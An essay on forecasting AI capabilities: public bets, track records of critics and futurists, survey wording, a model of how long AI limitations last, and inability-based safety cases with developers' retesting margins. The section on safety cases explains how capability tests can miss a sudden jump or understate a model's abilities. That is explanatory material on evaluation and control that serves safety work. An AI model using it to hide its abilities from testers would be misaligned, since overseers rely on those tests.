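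Alexander claimed victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. A team of professional image labellers then checked them and accepted one of the five prompts. They objected that the llama's bell was unclear and the basketball was more orange than red. In January 2024 the team tested newer models and accepted two prompts. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a 90% chance of a win in 2023, which was also too early. At the deadline, GPT-4o got all five right and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

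Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won on the specifics but rejects the suggestion that AI has mastered compositionality. Alexander himself found that GPT-4o failed a harder prompt for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The bet settled whether an image model could handle five prompts of moderate difficulty by June 2025. The result also counts against Vitor's explanation, because GPT-4o passed without being human-level AI. The bet couldn't settle whether image models can compose any scene a person can describe, because the bettors hadn't agreed on a test for that.

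The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is much broader and remains open. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, in which case Marcus gives $2,000. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. On the money alone, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning to accept these odds. The post says readers should not infer Marcus's confidence from them.

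Seven of the tasks are:

- following the plot of a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing accurate short biographies
- learning a new video game within hours
- writing legal briefs without invented cases
- producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement. Even if AI does all seven in the list, Brundage will lose unless it also does at least one of these three.

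That threshold helps explain forecasts that might seem inconsistent. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an 83% chance that Marcus would win. On a related question, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030.

Marcus and Brundage specify the configurations unusually well. The tasks must not require ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed, with around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can count even if no company has bothered to attempt it, as long as the judges find it feasible. For the mathematical task, they later proposed a test on 20 papers, all of which the AI must translate correctly. "Nobel-calibre" is much harder to define. It is unclear whether the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge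 and Claude produced in November 2026 would qualify, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and Alpöge chose the approach. The judges have broad discretion, so the result may depend partly on who they are.

### A sceptic's record, and forecasts that came due too early

People remember forecasts selectively, so a fair record needs a rule for collecting them. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu asked ChatGPT to list predictions by Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, without favouring right or wrong ones. Luu then read the posts and left out predictions that were untestable or almost certain to come true.

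Luu found that Zitron had generally been wrong, often about things he had stated with extreme confidence. Zitron wrote that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. In 2024 he argued that hallucinations would not get better, so AI performance had reached its ceiling. This argument wrongly assumed that AI products could improve only if the model itself stopped hallucinating. Luu had noted that year that letting a model run its code and try again until the tests passed already reduced the damage from such errors.

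Luu also defends Zitron against people online who said he had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Zitron had actually written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't score this prediction because it was almost certain to be right.

One reader's scoring is only moderately reliable, and less so when that reader finds the material exasperating. Luu expects the post to contain errors and suggests that a team of people who rate each prediction independently would do better. Some of the predictions concern company finances, which are weak evidence of what models can do.

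Enthusiasts have done badly under similar scrutiny. Luu earlier reviewed people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged every one of them nearly completely wrong. One was Ray Kurzweil, who expected very fast progress in AI and medicine. Kurzweil's supporters cite an accuracy of 86%, but Luu scored the same predictions at 7%.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of who made it or when. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. If forecasters in 1970 and 2010 both say "about twenty years", their answer probably reflects something other than evidence about AI.

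Recent forecasts have also missed their dates. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges "mostly false". It also records someone giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. None did, but OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The LEAP panel's forecast was too slow. In 2025 its experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040.

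Self-graded records fall between these extremes. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Because the same people choose the questions and grade the forecasts, the 48% hit rate can't be compared with anyone else's.

The panels underestimated progress on benchmarks, where AI developers work hard to raise scores, while the enthusiasts expected human-level AI and other broad changes too soon. A single correction, such as halving the time to every forecast date, wouldn't fix both errors. A forecast that a model will soon pass a given test therefore has a better record than a forecast that AI will soon replace people in a whole occupation.

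### How wording sets the scope

A survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) shows how a claim's scope can change when people repeat it. Of the 475 respondents, who were mostly from universities, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Others restated this as a finding that about three quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up large language models will lead to AGI.

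The restatement is more justified than it looks. If language models are among the current approaches, anyone who doubts that scaling all of them together would be enough should also doubt that scaling language models alone would be. But "current AI approaches" is vague, and some respondents may have counted only bigger networks and more data while others included reinforcement learning and tools.

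Dropping the word "scaling" changes the claim more. The respondents doubted that scaling would be enough to reach AGI. Someone can share that doubt and still expect AGI soon, through a new training method applied to language models. The phrase also contains no date, so the survey can't show how far away AGI is. And experts who call an outcome "unlikely" haven't ruled it out.

LEAP's question on AGI defines it as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The well-publicised median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, which is easy to overlook. An expert who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half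 of 80%, or 40%. A footnote to the same post by the Forecasting Research Institute sets a higher bar, describing AGI as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of such tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers pointed out that it had misread one of its own questions, according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later say that a scenario of AI progress had come about, but the report presented their answers as the chance of the scenario. These numbers can differ a lot. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks everyone would recognise it, should regard a share of zero as the most likely result.

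### Turning a failure into a forecast

A claim about an AI limitation becomes a forecast once it has a date and a test. For example, METR found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful to its staff. "AI can't design good evaluations" is too vague to check, so the table shows how to turn it into a claim that people could check.

| Part | Wording | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
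| Class of systems | Any AI system on public sale | Whether an unreleased model counts |
| Task | Design 20 new evaluations of AI research ability from a one-page brief | Whether improving an old evaluation counts |
| Configuration | Any tools customers can buy, up to $1,000 of computing per evaluation, no human help after the brief | Whether the machine or its user did the work |
| Date | 31 December 2027 | Whether the forecaster was wrong or just early |
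| Test | Five METR researchers, who don't know who designed what, judge whether they would use each one; success means at least five of the 20 win a majority | Whether "useful" has changed its meaning |

The judges should also see 20 evaluations designed by people. If they reject nearly all of those too, the standard is too high to show anything specific to AI. The forecaster then gives a probability, such as a 40% chance that no system will pass.

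A single threshold can be set too high or too low, so *Hurtling through 2026* uses two. For each of five subjects, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If AI manages both tasks in most subjects, the forecaster was too cautious, and if it manages neither, the forecaster was too bold.

It also helps to try the task on current systems first. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher chose difficult tasks from his own work, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and looked at where it went wrong before forecasting when it would succeed. An hour of testing is too short to prove that AI can't do a task, but it may show that the obstacle is a missing file or a bad prompt.

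The forecaster should then write down what would remove the limit. It is hard to train a model to design evaluations because no program can check whether a design is useful. A developer might get around that by paying experts to rate thousands of designs and rewarding the model for good ones. If a company announces such a project in March 2027, the forecaster should raise the estimated chance of success without waiting for a better score.

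A forecaster can estimate the probability from three kinds of evidence: the share of similar past failures that disappeared within a similar time (the base rate), how quickly scores on the task have been rising (the trend), and an account of why systems fail and what would have to change (the mechanism). The evaluation task has no trend yet, because METR has only one round of results. The base rate is also unknown, because researchers have mostly retested famous failures. The forecast would therefore rest mainly on the mechanism, and the forecaster should avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

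### A model of how long a limit lasts

A simple model shows how these pieces fit together. Let p be the chance that the limit is permanent for the named class of systems. If it isn't permanent, suppose that it has a half-life h, so that the chance it still stands halves every h months. The chance that the limit stands after t months is

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose p is 0.1 and h is 12 months. After 24 months the temporary part has halved twice, so S = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325. If the limit survives those 24 months, the chance that it is permanent rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.325, or about 0.31.

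| Months | Chance the limit still stands | Chance it is permanent, if it still stands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 24 | 0.325 | 0.31 |
| 36 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

These inputs are invented. Nobody has measured a general rate at which AI limitations disappear, and the answer depends heavily on the inputs. With a half-life of 6 months, the chance that the limitation lasts two years falls to 0.16, and with a half-life of 24 months it rises to 0.55.

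The model gives a reason to expect a long-standing failure to last longer than a new one. Under these assumptions, a new limit has a 55% chance of lasting another year, while one that has already lasted two years has a 65% chance. The higher figure applies only if people kept testing, so it doesn't apply to a failure that someone reported in 2024 and nobody has checked since.

We also can't tell from survival alone whether a limit is permanent or just slow to fall. Suppose no limits are permanent, but half of them have a half-life of 6 months and the other half 36 months. About 35% would remain after two years, nearly the same as in the first model. An argument that a limit is permanent needs a reason other than survival, such as a theorem whose premises the systems meet.

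The value of p depends on which systems the forecaster includes in the class. If GPT-4o, fixed in a particular version and configuration, can't do a task, it never will, so p is close to 1. If the class is "any AI system", one success by any developer ends the limit, so p is usually much lower. Someone who uses the first value for the second class will be far too confident that the limit will last.

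The constant half-life is the least realistic assumption. Several limits can disappear at once, as happened when developers introduced reasoning models. If a planner relies on ten limits, each with a 32.5% chance of lasting two years, about three will survive on average. But if the limits share a cause, the actual number may be closer to zero or ten.

### Safety arguments that rest on inability

AI developers use claims about a model's limitations to decide whether it is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds. In the simplest, the developer argues that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe.

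Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer first lists the ways a model could help someone do serious damage. For each one, it works out which abilities the model would need and chooses test tasks that stand in for them. If the model fails the tests, the developer concludes that it can't provide that help.

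An error in any step can make the conclusion wrong. The developer may have overlooked a route to the damage. The test tasks may need a skill that the real attack doesn't, in which case a model could fail the test and still be dangerous. Or the testers may not have tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. A good inability argument therefore uses tasks easier than the real attack, because a model that fails those will probably fail the attack too.

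Even a sound argument covers only the model tested, with the tools available at the time. Developers' safety frameworks deal with this through margins and rules for retesting. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The warning level had to be below the dangerous level by a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase. Even if a model was only just below the warning level, the next test should have come before further scaling reached the dangerous level.

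The policy also required tests every three months, because better tools and further training can improve a model without making it larger. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) required tests at every twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase or after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. All three companies have since revised these documents.

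A margin of this kind works if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute. It may fail if a new training method produces a jump, or if the ability requires many steps and the model suddenly succeeds at the last step it had been failing. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, the success rate in completed runs rose from zero to 100% within months.

Anthropic made such a judgement in November 2026, when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two risk thresholds for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance.

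Both positions can be right, because they concern different systems. Anthropic's judgement is about one model in November 2026, and Mowshowitz's doubt is about whichever model makes the jump. A negative result for Mythos 5.2 would show that its successor is also below the threshold only if the successor were a small enough improvement, which nobody can be sure of before training it.

Developers could make a surprise less likely by scoring each step of a dangerous task separately, because a model may improve at the steps before it can complete the whole task. They could also publish a forecast of each new model's scores before testing it. If the scores repeatedly exceeded the forecasts, the safety margin would be too small. A margin based on the largest jump between past models would be safer than one based on the average, though it would still fail if the next jump were larger.

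In addition to retesting on fixed dates, a developer needs to repeat the tests when it releases a stronger model, adds a tool, changes its training method, or learns that someone outside the company has got the model to do more than its own testers could. Such outside results matter because an argument that a model can't do something depends on how well testers drew out its abilities, and one outsider's success can refute it.

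### The cost of each error

A planner can wrongly assume that a limit will last or that it will soon end. The right response depends on the consequences of each mistake as well as its probability. Suppose that preparing for a limit to end takes resources worth C, and that being unprepared when it ends would cause an additional loss of L. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability that the limit ends within the planning period, multiplied by L, is greater than C.

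Under the invented figures above, the limit has a 67.5% chance of being overcome within two years, so preparation is worth up to about two-thirds of L. If the planner is 90% sure that the limit is permanent and keeps the 12-month half-life, the chance drops to 7.5%, and preparation is still worthwhile if it costs less than that share of L. For a model that might help someone make a new biological weapon, L is so large that even a small chance justifies considerable expense. A laboratory can therefore reasonably believe that its model can't help and still secure it as though it might.

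The opposite error can also do harm. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. If medical schools had followed this advice, hospitals would have been short of radiologists in the 2020s, when they still needed people to read scans, and training replacements would have taken many years.

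Hinton's forecast was mainly about reading images, but a decision about training radiologists depends on the whole job, which includes talking to other doctors, carrying out procedures and taking responsibility for the result. A hospital that expects software to read scans well by a certain date can wait to buy it until it passes a local trial, and keep training radiologists until the trial shows which parts of their work it can take over. If the software comes late, the hospital has lost little. But if a laboratory releases a model's weights because it wrongly believes the model can't help with weapons, it can't recall the copies.
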